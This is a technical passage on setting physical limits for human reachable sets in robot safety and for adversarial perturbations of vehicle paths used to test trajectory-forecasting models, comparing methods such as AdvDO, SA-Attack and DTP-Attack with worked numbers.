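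Recordings of real workers can make such a system more efficient without changing the assumed walking speed. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues used cameras in two factories to record where people stood and walked over several shifts. A larger protective zone lets the robot move faster but stops it more often for passers-by. The researchers therefore replayed the recordings against several possible zones and chose the one that would lose the least time. For one robot, this reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity across the two sites rose by 9 per cent on average. The calculation still assumed that a person might walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second at any moment, and a safety engineer had to review each proposal.

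### Everywhere an arm could be

A reachable set contains every position that a person could occupy by a given time without breaking the kinematic limits, so unlike a fixed distance, it accounts for how that person is moving. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich uses these sets to control robots. Before each short movement, the robot's software calculates the person's reachable set for the time needed to make the movement and then stop. If the robot would enter the set, it makes a stop that the software has already checked.

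The inputs are the current position and velocity of each joint, the measurement error, the limits on speed and acceleration, and the time *t*. The exact reachable set is generally impossible to compute, as *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes, so the software calculates a slightly larger set that is sure to contain it. Pereira and Althoff use spheres for this in *A Cartesian-Space Method for Calculating Human Reachable Occupancy*. Let *y* be the joint's measured position, *ẏ* its measured velocity, and *δ*<sub>y</sub> and *δ*<sub>ẏ</sub> their measurement errors.

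| Limit used | Centre of the sphere | Radius of the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | *y* + *ẏt* | *δ*<sub>y</sub> + *δ*<sub>ẏ</sub>*t* + ½*a*<sub>max</sub>*t*² |
| Speed | *y* | *δ*<sub>y</sub> + *v*<sub>max</sub>*t* |

A third sphere, centred on the shoulder, has a radius equal to the length of the outstretched arm, since a hand can't be further from the shoulder than that. The software then adds the thickness of the arm and the size of the hand. Pereira and Althoff explain in *Overapproximative Arm Occupancy Prediction for Human-Robot Co-existence Built from Archetypal Movements* that several crude sets can replace one complicated one, because if every set contains all the reachable positions, so does their overlap. The robot is therefore safe if it stays out of any one of the sets.

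Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, in *SaRA*, present a tool that extends this method to the whole body. Their limits on acceleration are 50 metres per second squared for arms and hands, 25 for the head and 20 for the torso, with a top speed of 2 metres per second for all of them. For a hand that starts at rest, and ignoring measurement error, the radius grows as follows:

| Time | From the acceleration limit | From the speed limit |
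|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1 cm | 4 cm |
| 0.08 s | 16 cm | 16 cm |
| 0.2 s | 1 m | 40 cm |
| 0.5 s | 6.25 m | 1 m |

The acceleration limit gives the smaller set at first, but its radius grows with the square of time. After 0.08 seconds the speed limit gives a smaller set, and later the length of the arm may give the smallest. The time the robot needs to stop therefore has a large effect on how much space it must avoid. In tests of SaRA with a robot arm, the braking time averaged 0.187 seconds and reached 0.528.

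### Checking the sets against recorded motion

The accuracy of a reachable set depends on the limits used to calculate it. Pereira and Althoff checked the limits they had chosen against 289 recordings from a public motion-capture library at Carnegie Mellon University: 96 of everyday movements, 67 of sport, 58 of dance and 68 of acrobatics. At each moment of a recording, they calculated the arm's reachable set and checked whether the arm was inside it 17, 33 and 50 milliseconds later.

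The sets contained the arm in every everyday recording, but a few movements in the other categories went outside them. When Pereira and Althoff halved the limits on speed and acceleration, some everyday movements also went outside the sets, which is good evidence that the original limits were not excessive. A simpler set based on the ISO speed of 1.6 metres per second failed to contain some movements in every category. That comparison is a little unfair to the ISO figure, because ISO chose its speeds for positioning safeguards, not for predicting where a hand will be in the next twentieth of a second. But it shows that a tester shouldn't treat those speeds as the fastest a hand can move.

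The simpler sphere-based method did about as well. Across 151 recordings from the same library, the speed and position sets always contained the arm, while the acceleration set failed to contain it in one of 32 basketball recordings and four of 13 other sports recordings. Such a check can prove that a limit is too low but not that it is high enough, however many recordings it uses.

The group's limits also differ widely between papers. SaRA's limit of 50 metres per second squared for a hand is less than a third of the 170 implied by the fastest elbow movement in the arm study. In a skeleton recorded at 30 frames per second, a limit of 50 allows a perturbation to shift a wrist about 3 centimetres in a single frame, while 170 allows about 9. SaRA did contain every movement in its own tests, but these covered only four kinds of movement, including punches and a headbutt aimed at the robot.

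Newer work replaces fixed limits with learned ones. Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, trained a model to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds. They used separate recordings to choose a sphere for each joint that should contain its true position 99.99 per cent of the time. The resulting sets had a median volume of 0.09 cubic metres, compared with 0.69 for sets that allow for movement at 2 metres per second in any direction, so the robot had much more room to work. But the true position was outside the learned sets 0.016 per cent of the time, about thirty times as often as for the fixed-speed sets (0.0005 per cent).

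Both error rates exclude fast movements, because Thumm and colleagues removed all test motions in which any part of the body moved faster than 2 metres per second. The statistical guarantee for the learned sets holds only for people who move like those in the calibration recordings. It is therefore least likely to cover unusual movements, which are also the hardest for such a model.

### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

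Wide limits force a machine to prepare for behaviour that almost nobody shows. Graubohm and colleagues calculated how slowly an automated car must drive past a parked motorhome if a child might step out from behind it. With a reaction time *t*<sub>R</sub>, a braking deceleration *a* and a distance Δ*s* to the point where the child might appear, the car can stop in time only if its speed is below

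$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{t_R^2a^2+2a\,\Delta s}-t_Ra$$

To stop within 10 metres, with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared, a car can travel at no more than 6.6 metres per second, or 24 kilometres an hour. On ice, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 13 kilometres an hour. The car has to obey this limit for as long as a child could still get in front of it, which depends on how fast the child might run.

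In a simulation, a car drove down a narrow street past three motorhomes. The drive took 16.8 seconds at the speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour, 29.1 seconds when the researchers assumed good brakes and pedestrians who walk at 1.6 metres per second, and 76 seconds when they assumed ice, slow reactions and sprinting pedestrians. In the last case, the calculated speed limit fell below one centimetre per second next to the motorhomes.

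Even the moderate assumptions leave out the people who are most at risk. Graubohm and colleagues took their walking speed of 1.6 metres per second from ISO 13855, which excludes running and anybody under 14, although a running child is the obvious danger on such a street. The assumptions also miss falls, since a head in free fall exceeds SaRA's limit of 2 metres per second after a fifth of a second, when it has dropped only about 20 centimetres. Athletes and people snatching a hand away from something hot can also exceed limits based on ordinary movement.

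Measurements cannot determine how much of this behaviour a machine should allow for. Graubohm and colleagues want a public debate about which collisions society will accept as unavoidable. Pereira and Althoff think legislators and standards committees should decide which movements the limits must cover. They suggest that a workshop may be able to ignore acrobatics if it bans them.

Badly chosen limits have different consequences in robot safety and in robustness testing. When a robot uses limits to avoid people, limits that are too wide slow it down, but limits that are too narrow can lead to someone's death. In a test of a forecaster, limits that are too wide produce meaningless failures on motions people can't make, while limits that are too narrow hide failures on motions they can. For example, a tester who adopted the ISO walking speed would never see a pedestrian forecaster fail on a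 perturbed path at 4 metres per second, although most healthy adults can run that fast.

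## How are driving limits built into a perturbed vehicle path?

A search that moves each position freely usually produces a path too jagged for a car to drive, so the search method has to enforce the chosen driving limits. Some methods move the positions and then correct the path. Others change the car's acceleration and steering and calculate the positions from those. The choice of method affects which paths a test can reach and how large an error it finds.

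### Shrinking the perturbation until it fits

Zhang and colleagues perturb the positions directly. Their three-standard-deviation limits apply to speed, and to acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) both along and across the direction of travel. The check also covers three recorded points before and after the altered stretch, so that stretch can't begin or end with a jump.

The perturbation also may not move any position by more than 1 metre. Lanes in the data are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane has a metre to spare on each side.

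The limits come from the statistics of each dataset, and they differ a great deal:

| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along the path (m/s²) | Acceleration across it (m/s²) | Jerk along the path (m/s³) | Jerk across it (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

If the perturbed path breaks any limit, the method multiplies the whole perturbation *δ* by the largest factor *λ* that brings the path back within all of them:

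$$\max\lambda\quad\text{such that}\quad X+\lambda\delta\ \text{obeys every limit},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1$$

Suppose a car in nuScenes travels at a steady 10 metres per second, with half a second between samples, and the search moves one position forward by 0.5 metres. The accelerations around that point become +2, −4 and +2 metres per second squared. The middle value exceeds the limit of 2.6. The acceleration also changes by 6 metres per second squared in half a second, which is a jerk of 12 metres per second cubed, about three times the limit. The method therefore sets *λ* to about 0.33, which reduces the shift to 16 centimetres. It also reduces every other shift in the path to a third of its size, including those that broke no limit.

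The limits on acceleration along the path vary almost sevenfold across the three datasets, although cars can brake about equally hard in all of them. On NGSIM and nuScenes the perturbed car can't brake firmly, while on Apolloscape it can slightly exceed what tyres allow on a dry road. A model's results on the three datasets therefore come from quite different tests.

Limiting sideways acceleration also fails to limit path curvature at low speed. At 1 metre per second, a path can turn with a radius of 1.1 metres and stay within the nuScenes limit of 0.9 metres per second squared, but an ordinary car needs a radius of about five metres. This is one way the method can produce undrivable paths. When Cao and colleagues applied it to nuScenes, 9 to 14 per cent of the paths broke a realistic curvature limit, depending on the model under attack. In one of their examples, the car turns almost 90 degrees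 within a short distance.

Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, keep the same limits but give each time step its own factor. If one position has moved too far, the method can shrink that shift without changing the others, which preserves more of the perturbation. However, acceleration depends on three neighbouring positions, so shrinking one shift changes the acceleration at the points beside it, and the tester has to check those again. Tan and colleagues also assume that the original recording obeys the limits, but a recording of an ordinary firm stop may exceed limits as tight as those for NGSIM.

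### Following the path with a simulated car

Another approach is to search first and make the path drivable afterwards. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) begins with projected gradient descent, limiting only how far each position may move, so the resulting reference path need not be drivable. A simulated car then tries to follow that path, and the path the car takes becomes the perturbed input.

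At each step, the simulated car looks ahead by a distance *p*, which Yin and colleagues set to two seconds of travel at the average speed. If the reference path at that distance lies *d* metres to one side, the car needs a curvature of

$$\kappa_{\text{desired}}=\frac{2d}{p^2}$$

At 5 metres per second, the car looks 10 metres ahead. If the reference path there is half a metre to the left, the car needs a curvature of 0.01 per metre, a gentle turn with a radius of 100 metres. It moves forward 20 centimetres and repeats the calculation.

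The method also limits how quickly the curvature can change. Along each 20-centimetre piece, the curvature changes in proportion to distance. This makes the piece a clothoid, the curve road engineers use to join a straight to a bend. If a path went directly from a straight line into a circular arc, the driver would have to turn the steering wheel instantly at the join. The final target is the first position of the recorded future, so the altered past leads smoothly into the recorded future.

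None of the resulting paths needed an acceleration above 1.8 metres per second squared, whereas about 10 per cent of the paths that Yin and colleagues generated with the method of Zhang and colleagues needed more than 6. The gentler paths still raised the average displacement error by 120 per cent across the models and datasets tested, which is good evidence that the forecasters can fail on easily drivable motion.

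Because the accelerations are low, a test of this kind is unlikely to reveal how a forecaster handles hard braking. The method samples the finished path at equal intervals, so the car's speed along it hardly varies.

### Changing the controls instead of the positions

AdvDO, the method of Cao and colleagues, perturbs a car's control inputs, which are its acceleration *a* and path curvature *κ*. Schumann and colleagues adopted this approach in 2025. The tester works out which control inputs would have produced the recorded positions, alters those inputs, and calculates the new positions with a vehicle model. This simple model describes a car that always moves in the direction it points and never slides.

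In the version of Schumann and colleagues, the car at time *t* has a position (*x*, *y*), a speed *v* and a heading *θ*. The acceleration changes its speed, and the curvature changes its heading:

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\Delta t\,a_t\qquad\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\Delta t\,\kappa_t\,v_t$$

The car then travels for one step at the new speed and in the new direction:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\Delta t\,v_{t+1}\cos\theta_{t+1}\qquad\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\Delta t\,v_{t+1}\sin\theta_{t+1}$$

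The inverse model recovers the control inputs from the recording. The distance between two successive positions gives the speed, and the direction from one to the other gives the heading. Then

$$a_t=\frac{v_{t+1}-v_t}{\Delta t}\qquad\qquad \kappa_t=\frac{\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t}{v_t\,\Delta t}$$

Suppose a car covers 40 centimetres in one tenth of a second and 42 in the next, and its heading turns by 0.04 radians (about 2 degrees) between the two intervals. Its speed rises from 4.0 to 4.2 metres per second, so its acceleration *a* is 2 metres per second squared. Its curvature is 0.04 / (4.0 × 0.1) = 0.1 per metre.

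If the tester adds 2 to the acceleration and 0.05 to the curvature, the new speed is 4.4 metres per second and the heading turns by 0.06 radians. The car ends this step about 2 centimetres from its recorded position. All later positions change too, because the car starts the next step with a different position, speed and heading.

The first recorded position has no earlier one to compare it with, so Schumann and colleagues assume that speed and heading stay constant over the first two steps. A car that rolls backwards would appear to turn 180 degrees in an instant, so if the direction of movement changes by more than 90 degrees, the inverse model treats the car as having switched between forward and reverse.

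The search may alter the control inputs within these bounds:

$$-2\le\delta_a\le 2\ \text{m/s}^2\qquad\qquad a_{\min}\le a+\delta_a\le a_{\max}$$

$$-0.05\le\delta_\kappa\le 0.05\ \text{per metre}\qquad\qquad -0.2\le\kappa+\delta_\kappa\le 0.2\ \text{per metre}$$

The bounds on the left keep the driving close to what was recorded, and the bounds on the right keep the total within what the car can do. For example, if the curvature limit is 0.2 per metre, a turn with a radius of five metres, and the recorded curvature is 0.18, the search can add at most 0.02. The values *a*<sub>min</sub> and *a*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest accelerations in the dataset.

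These bounds make projection easy because each control input has its own permitted interval. If a gradient step moves an input outside its interval, the search resets it to the nearest endpoint and leaves the other inputs unchanged. Shrinking a perturbation of positions to satisfy the limits is harder because every position affects several accelerations.

When a recording is sparsely sampled, AdvDO first has to reconstruct a denser path by adding points along straight lines between the recorded ones. It then adjusts the path's control inputs until the path passes close to the recorded points and looks drivable. It starts its search for a failure from this adjusted path.

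AdvDO uses both penalties and fixed bounds to keep a path drivable, and the fixed bounds appear to do more of the work. Cao, Xiao and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material*, give the penalty for a quantity such as acceleration as

$$z-\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)+0.5$$

where *z* is 0 at the lower limit and 1 at the upper one, and the sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. This expression is zero at the lower limit, rises throughout the permitted range and becomes negative below it. It would therefore reward braking harder than the car can, which suggests a misprint. The search also projects acceleration and curvature back inside fixed bounds after each step, and this prevents such braking whatever the penalty does.

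### Small changes add up

Bounds on acceleration don't keep a car close to its recorded path. Suppose the search adds the full 2 metres per second squared at every step of a track with twelve positions, a tenth of a second apart. In the vehicle model of Schumann and colleagues, the extra distance after *n* steps is

$$2\times 0.1^2\times(1+2+\dots+n)$$

| Steps | Extra speed (m/s) | Extra distance (m) |
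|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 2.2 | 1.32 |

(The version in the supplement by Cao and colleagues moves the car at its speed before each acceleration rather than after it, which gives 1.10 metres after eleven steps.)

Schumann and colleagues allow a displacement of at most 0.9 metres, because their lanes are 3.5 metres wide and their cars 1.7. The car in the table reaches that limit at the ninth step, when it is travelling 1.8 metres per second faster than in the recording, so the search has to reduce the acceleration well before then. An extra acceleration held constant for all eleven steps can be at most 1.36 metres per second squared. The displacement limit and the acceleration limit therefore both restrict the test.

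The search can't enforce this displacement limit by clipping, because each position depends on all the earlier control inputs. Instead, Schumann and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, where *d* is the distance from the recorded path:

$$-\ln(0.9-d)$$

The penalty is about 0.1 when *d* is zero and 2.3 when *d* is 0.8 metres, and it grows without bound as *d* approaches 0.9. If a gradient step would still take the car past the limit, the search halves the step until it doesn't.

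The distance *d* can mean either the distance to the car's recorded position at the same moment, which limits how far the car may run ahead or fall behind, or the shortest distance to any part of the recorded path, which counts only sideways movement. If a driver brakes early but stays on the same line, *d* could be several metres under the first definition and zero under the second.

The effect of the displacement limit depends on the model and the traffic. In a 2026 follow-up, Schumann and colleagues attacked two forecasters under three limits, using left turns from the driving simulator and recordings from German roundabouts. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

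| Model and setting | Unperturbed | Limit of 0.25 m | Limit of 0.5 m | Limit of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

On left turns, Trajectron++ looks fairly robust with a perturbation limit of 0.25 metres and much less so with a limit of 1 metre. On roundabouts, perturbations within 0.25 metres already cause most of the loss in performance. A test at a single limit would miss this difference, so testers should report results for several. Zhang and colleagues also tested more than one limit when they perturbed positions on Apolloscape. The average displacement error rose by 239 per cent with a limit of 1 metre and by 86 per cent with a limit of 0.2 metres.

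### When the tyres would slip

A path can satisfy the vehicle model and still be impossible to drive, because the model ignores grip. Sideways acceleration is *v*²*κ*, so the same change in curvature requires much more grip at higher speed. For a car that was driving straight, adding the permitted 0.05 per metre has these effects:

| Speed | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 0.8 m/s² |
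| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5 m/s² |
| 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) | 9 m/s² |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 20 m/s² |

Grip on a dry road allows an acceleration of about 9 metres per second squared, so the curvature bound is reasonable for a slow turn at a junction but far too loose for a fast road.

The displacement limit doesn't prevent this. For example, if a car is travelling straight at 20 metres per second, the search could add a curvature of 0.05 per metre for two steps of a tenth of a second, then subtract the same amount for two steps. The car would move about 0.8 metres to the left and end up pointing straight ahead again. It would stay within the 0.9-metre limit and both curvature bounds, but its tyres would need more than twice the grip available on dry asphalt.

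A tester can prevent this by making the curvature limit depend on speed and braking:

$$|\kappa|\le\min\left(0.2,\ \frac{\sqrt{(\mu g)^2-a^2}}{v^2}\right)$$

If *μg* is 9 metres per second squared, the path of a car travelling at 20 metres per second may have a curvature of at most 0.0225 per metre, or about 0.017 per metre if the car is also braking at 6 metres per second squared. For a wet or icy road, the tester would lower *μ*.

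The bounds of Schumann and colleagues also allow the control inputs to jump from one step to the next. To change the curvature by 0.05 per metre, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres has to turn its front wheels by about 8 degrees. With a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, the driver has to turn the steering wheel by about 115 degrees in a tenth of a second. Switching from an extra 0.05 in one direction to 0.05 in the other would require turning it twice as far in the same time, which is probably too fast for any driver. Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how quickly curvature changes, and Zhang and colleagues reduce it by limiting jerk.

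Cao and colleagues report no violations for AdvDO's own paths, but they explain that this measure counts only violations of the curvature limit. It doesn't show that the tyres could have held the car on those paths.

### Which method finds the larger error?

Schumann and colleagues compared perturbed positions and perturbed controls in a 2025 experiment on left turns, using Trajectron++ as the forecaster. The results below are for searches that maximised the ADE and did not constrain the car's future path.

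| Perturbation | ADE (m) | Average of the largest displacements (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | – | 0.5 |
| Free positions | 4.045 | 0.77 | 53.4 |
| Positions with the bounds of Zhang and colleagues | 3.073 | 0.71 | 49.4 |
| Control inputs | 1.030 | 0.84 | 1.7 |

The paths from both position methods required average accelerations of more than 30 metres per second squared in every version of the test, including those in which the search tried to make the model predict a collision. Their average curvatures were at least 20 per metre, equivalent to turning in a circle ten centimetres across. The curvature figure is less informative than it looks, because the formula divides by speed. Under the rule for reversing, a curvature of 20 per metre can arise only when the car covers less than 8 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so cars that were almost stationary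 probably account for much of the average.

The bounds of Zhang and colleagues made surprisingly little difference. An average acceleration of 49 metres per second squared can pass only if the limit is at least that high. Schumann and colleagues attribute this to collisions in their dataset, which loosened the bounds. Their own method took its highest and lowest permitted accelerations from the same data, but it also limited the change at each step to 2 metres per second squared, which kept the perturbed driving close to the original. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using unchecked dataset statistics to set limits, but it reveals little about what happens when the bounds on positions are sensible.

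Cao and colleagues had already repeated the method of Zhang and colleagues with limits taken from real vehicles, including a curvature limit, and compared it with AdvDO on nuScenes. The table gives the average displacement error in metres for Trajectron++ and for AgentFormer, another forecaster, both with access to a map.

| Perturbation | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
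| Positions, original bounds | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Positions, corrected bounds | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| Control inputs | 3.39 | 3.20 |

In the AdvDO experiment, the order is reversed, and perturbing the control inputs causes the largest error. The two experiments are compatible because their limits on the position methods were very different. In the 2025 experiment, these methods could use accelerations of around 50 metres per second squared, while in the AdvDO experiment the corrected bounds made them almost harmless.

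AdvDO found damaging paths for the same models on the same data, so the small errors in the third row don't show that the forecasters are robust. The errors are probably small because shrinking the perturbation is a poor way to search. Once one point reaches a limit, the whole perturbation has to stop growing, even if the rest of the path could change much further. When control inputs vary separately, the search can keep changing the others after one reaches its limit. A tester who gets a small error by shrinking position perturbations should therefore repeat the test with control inputs before concluding that a model is robust.

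Some of AdvDO's advantage may come from moving the point where the forecast begins, while the recorded future used for scoring stays where it was. The last row is for a version that fixes the car's state at the start of the observed track, which leaves that point free to move. When Cao and colleagues fixed the state at the moment of prediction instead, the error fell to 2.23 metres for AgentFormer and 2.48 for Trajectron++. Much of the larger error therefore depends on moving the starting point, but even the lower figures are well above those for positions with corrected bounds.

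### Is staying close to the original enough?

Li and colleagues' DTP-Attack looks for the smallest alteration that still causes a failure, and it sets no explicit limits during the search. They argue that rigid limits keep the search stuck at poor solutions, and that fixed ones can't suit both motorways and junctions. They think a path that stays close enough to a real recording will be physically plausible without explicit limits.

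Both complaints have some basis. The weak results from shrinking positions seem to come from a search that got stuck, and the calculation of sideways acceleration shows that one curvature limit can't suit every speed. But neither complaint justifies dropping the limits, because perturbing control inputs largely avoids the first problem and a limit that depends on speed solves the second.

Li and colleagues don't measure the acceleration or curvature of their altered paths, so their results don't directly test whether staying close to the original path is enough to keep an altered one within driving limits. They report prediction errors, how often the forecast misses or leaves the road, and the size of the alteration. They describe that size as a mean squared error but give it in metres, from 0.12 to 0.45. If the numbers are squared distances, the typical shifts are between about 0.35 and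 0.67 metres.

Even if 0.45 metres is the right figure, whether a car could follow a path shifted by that much depends on the sampling rate. With half a second between samples, as in their data, moving one position by 0.45 metres changes the acceleration by 3.6 metres per second squared, and moving neighbouring positions in opposite directions changes it by 7.2. A car can brake that hard on a dry road, though few can speed up that fast. With a tenth of a second between samples, the same shifts would change the acceleration by 90 and 180 metres per second squared. Keeping the perturbed path close to the original therefore gives some protection against undrivable paths when the data is coarsely sampled, but almost none when samples are much closer together.

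Li and colleagues apply explicit limits when they count successes. When an attack is meant to make a car appear to turn, change lanes, speed up or slow down, it succeeds only if the forecast moves far enough in the chosen direction and the perturbed path satisfies the vehicle model from SA-Attack. Between 41 and 81 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the forecasting model and dataset. The search keeps only steps that leave the forecast wrong, so many of the unsuccessful attacks may have failed because the path was not drivable. If so, keeping the path close to the original often did not make it drivable.

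Checking the limits at the end of the search keeps impossible paths out of the success rate. But when a path fails the check, the tester does not learn whether a drivable path would have caused the forecaster to mispredict in the same scene. Applying the limits throughout the search allows the tester to look for such a path.

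## Does the recorded future still give the right answer?

Even when a perturbed path stays within every driving limit, the car may no longer be able to follow its recorded future. Most tests still score the forecast against that future.

Suppose the search adds 1 metre per second squared of acceleration throughout a track of twelve positions, a tenth of a second apart. At the moment of prediction, the car is 0.66 metres ahead of its recorded position and 1.1 metres per second faster. To reach its next recorded position on time, it would need extra braking of 77 metres per second squared, more than eight times what tyres can provide. It can probably still make the same turn only slightly early. But if it stays 1.1 metres per second faster for the next twelve steps, even a perfect forecast of its motion has an ADE of about 1.4 metres against the recording.

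The mismatch is worse when the car can no longer make the turn. On a wet road where the tyres can provide 5 metres per second squared of lateral acceleration, a car can follow a bend with a radius of 10 metres at up to 7.1 metres per second. A car that entered the bend at 6.5 in the recording could make it, but the altered car enters at 7.6 and can't. "No left turn" is now the right prediction. As Schumann and colleagues point out, the attack then fails too, because it was meant to make the automated vehicle expect no turn before the car turned anyway.

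### Altering the past and the future together

One remedy is to make the altered path rejoin the recording, as Yin and colleagues do in SA-Attack. If the car's position, heading and speed match the recording where the paths meet, the car can follow the recorded future exactly. This strict condition excludes a car that arrives slightly late but turns as planned.

The 2025 method of Schumann and colleagues allows that kind of variation. Its search can change the control inputs for both the past and the future, and the vehicle model simulates the two as one continuous trajectory, so the altered future starts from the position, speed and heading that the altered past produced. The forecaster receives only the altered past.

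To preserve the manoeuvre, the search applies its logarithmic displacement penalty, or barrier, to each half of the path. With *X̃* and *Ỹ* for the altered past and future, and *Ŷ* for the forecast made from *X̃*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathrm{ADE}(\hat Y,Y)\;-\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{past}}\ln\big(0.9-d(\tilde x_t)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{future}}\ln\big(0.9-d(\tilde y_t)\big)$$

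where *H* and *T* are the numbers of past and future positions. The forecast doesn't depend on the altered future, so changing the future controls can't increase the error directly. Their only job is to show that the car could still complete something close to its original manoeuvre. If the altered approach would carry the car too far from its recorded path later on, the barrier pushes the search back towards a gentler approach.

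In the main version, *d* is the distance between each past position and the recorded position at the same moment, but for future positions it is only the distance to the recorded path. Schumann and colleagues consider this looser bound sufficient to preserve the manoeuvre. Another version uses the path distance for the past as well and adds a penalty on the car's position at the moment of prediction, because the car must still be able to turn safely then.

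The path bound preserves the shape of a manoeuvre better than its timing. A driver who turns in front of an oncoming vehicle may follow the same line as one who stops to let it pass, so in a forecast of several seconds, the altered car could switch from going first to waiting without leaving its recorded path. A tester who cares about that decision also needs a bound on timing.

Constraining the future also achieves little without a vehicle model. In a 2024 master's thesis, which Schumann and colleagues developed into the 2025 paper, Jeroen Hagenus applied the same constraint to an attack that moves positions freely. The ADE was 4.045 metres without the constraint and 4.074 with it. In the example Hagenus examined, the search left the future unchanged, and the car jumped from its last altered position to its first recorded future position. The method had no penalty for this jump.

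### How much of the error came from the wrong answer?

When the search changed control inputs instead, the constraint had a large effect. The table compares searches that maximised ADE with searches that maximised FDE. The last column shows the rise in ADE above its unperturbed value of 0.115 metres, divided by the displacement.

| Search maximised | Future constrained | ADE (m) | Average of the largest displacements (m) | Extra ADE per metre of displacement |
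|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | No | 1.030 | 0.841 | 1.09 |
| ADE | Yes | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.90 |
| FDE | No | 1.059 | 0.856 | 1.10 |
| FDE | Yes | 0.581 | 0.459 | 1.02 |

Smaller perturbations could explain nearly all of the fall in ADE in the first pair of rows, since displacement fell by 82 per cent and the extra error by 85 per cent. An unreachable reference could still have contributed, because the recorded future becomes a worse reference as the displacement grows. Separating the two causes would require comparing constrained and unconstrained searches at the same displacement, which Schumann and colleagues did not do.

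The ADE search's result of 0.250 metres also understates the error possible under the constraint. The FDE search stayed within the same limits and produced an ADE of 0.581 metres, more than twice as large. The ADE search must have stopped well short of the worst case, perhaps because the barriers outweighed the error in its loss.

In both versions, Schumann and colleagues also calculate the ADE against the original future, even though they constrain the altered one. Changes to the control inputs accumulate, so the displacement is usually largest near the last observed position, where the forecast begins. A forecaster that correctly predicted the altered car's motion from there would carry that displacement into every later step and score roughly one metre of error per metre of displacement, which is close to what the last column shows. Much of the measured error may therefore be this offset,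 even with the constraint.

A fairer score would compare the forecast with the nearest future that the altered car could still follow while keeping to its manoeuvre:

$$\min_{\tilde Y\,\in\,C_Y(\tilde X)}\mathrm{ADE}(\hat Y,\tilde Y)$$

Here *C<sub>Y</sub>*(*X̃*) is the set of allowed futures after the altered past. A forecast of any drivable version of the turn would score zero, and a forecast of no turn would score badly only if the turn was still possible. The score tolerates differences in timing, so it would work best alongside a test of whether the forecaster's probabilities are realistic.

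The AdvDO experiments partly test this. Cao and colleagues fixed the car's state at the moment of prediction, which guarantees that the recorded future is reachable, and the attack still caused some additional error. The error was smaller than without the fixed state, but fixing the state also restricts the perturbation, so the difference doesn't show how much using the recorded future as the reference matters.

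The averages in the table also come mostly from scenes unlike the left-turn example. The 2025 paper describes its 1,024 recordings as left turns, but Hagenus's thesis, which reports the same results, lists only 53 turning cars and 973 stationary ones. Hagenus selected scenes in which the two vehicles were likely to interact, which removed most of the turns. Hagenus warns in the thesis that the stationary cars can strongly influence the results.

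For a stationary car, the recorded path is a single point, so the path bound also limits movement along the road. Suppose the search makes such a car roll forward 0.84 metres with steady acceleration. The car is then moving at 1.4 metres per second and, under the method's limit of 2 metres per second squared, needs about another 0.4 metres to stop, which takes it past the 0.9-metre bound. The constraint would therefore rule out this perturbation. Ruling out such perturbations probably explains much of the fall in displacement, but it has little to do with whether a left turn remains possible.

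The large errors of Trajectron++ on roundabouts, which Schumann and colleagues found in 2026 with the same constraint on the future, are harder to explain by an offset. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, a system for comparing forecasters, found even larger rises over six seconds. They scored the best of six predictions for each scene, in metres:

| Forecaster | Unperturbed | Limit of 0.25 m | Limit of 1 m |
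|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.735 | 1.821 | 2.319 |
| AutoBot | 1.646 | 14.477 | 14.494 |
| Wayformer | 1.359 | 10.178 | 10.228 |

Moving the car by 25 centimetres can't account for an error of 14 metres. However, AutoBot's and Wayformer's errors hardly depend on the size of the perturbation. They are also almost the same when the search targets a different forecaster. Schumann and colleagues conclude that an attacker wouldn't need access to the forecaster inside the vehicle. These models may instead be reacting to something common to all the altered recordings, such as the smoothing the method applies. Passing the recordings through the vehicle model without any perturbation would show which explanation is right.

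### A collision that the forecast misses

Some tests can avoid the old future altogether. In the false negative collision test of Schumann and colleagues, the altered car drives into the ego vehicle while the forecast continues to show a safe path. The search minimises the sum of two distances:

$$\min_t\lVert\tilde y_t-y^{\text{ego}}_t\rVert\;+\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert\bar y_t(\tilde X)-\bar y_t(X)\big\rVert$$

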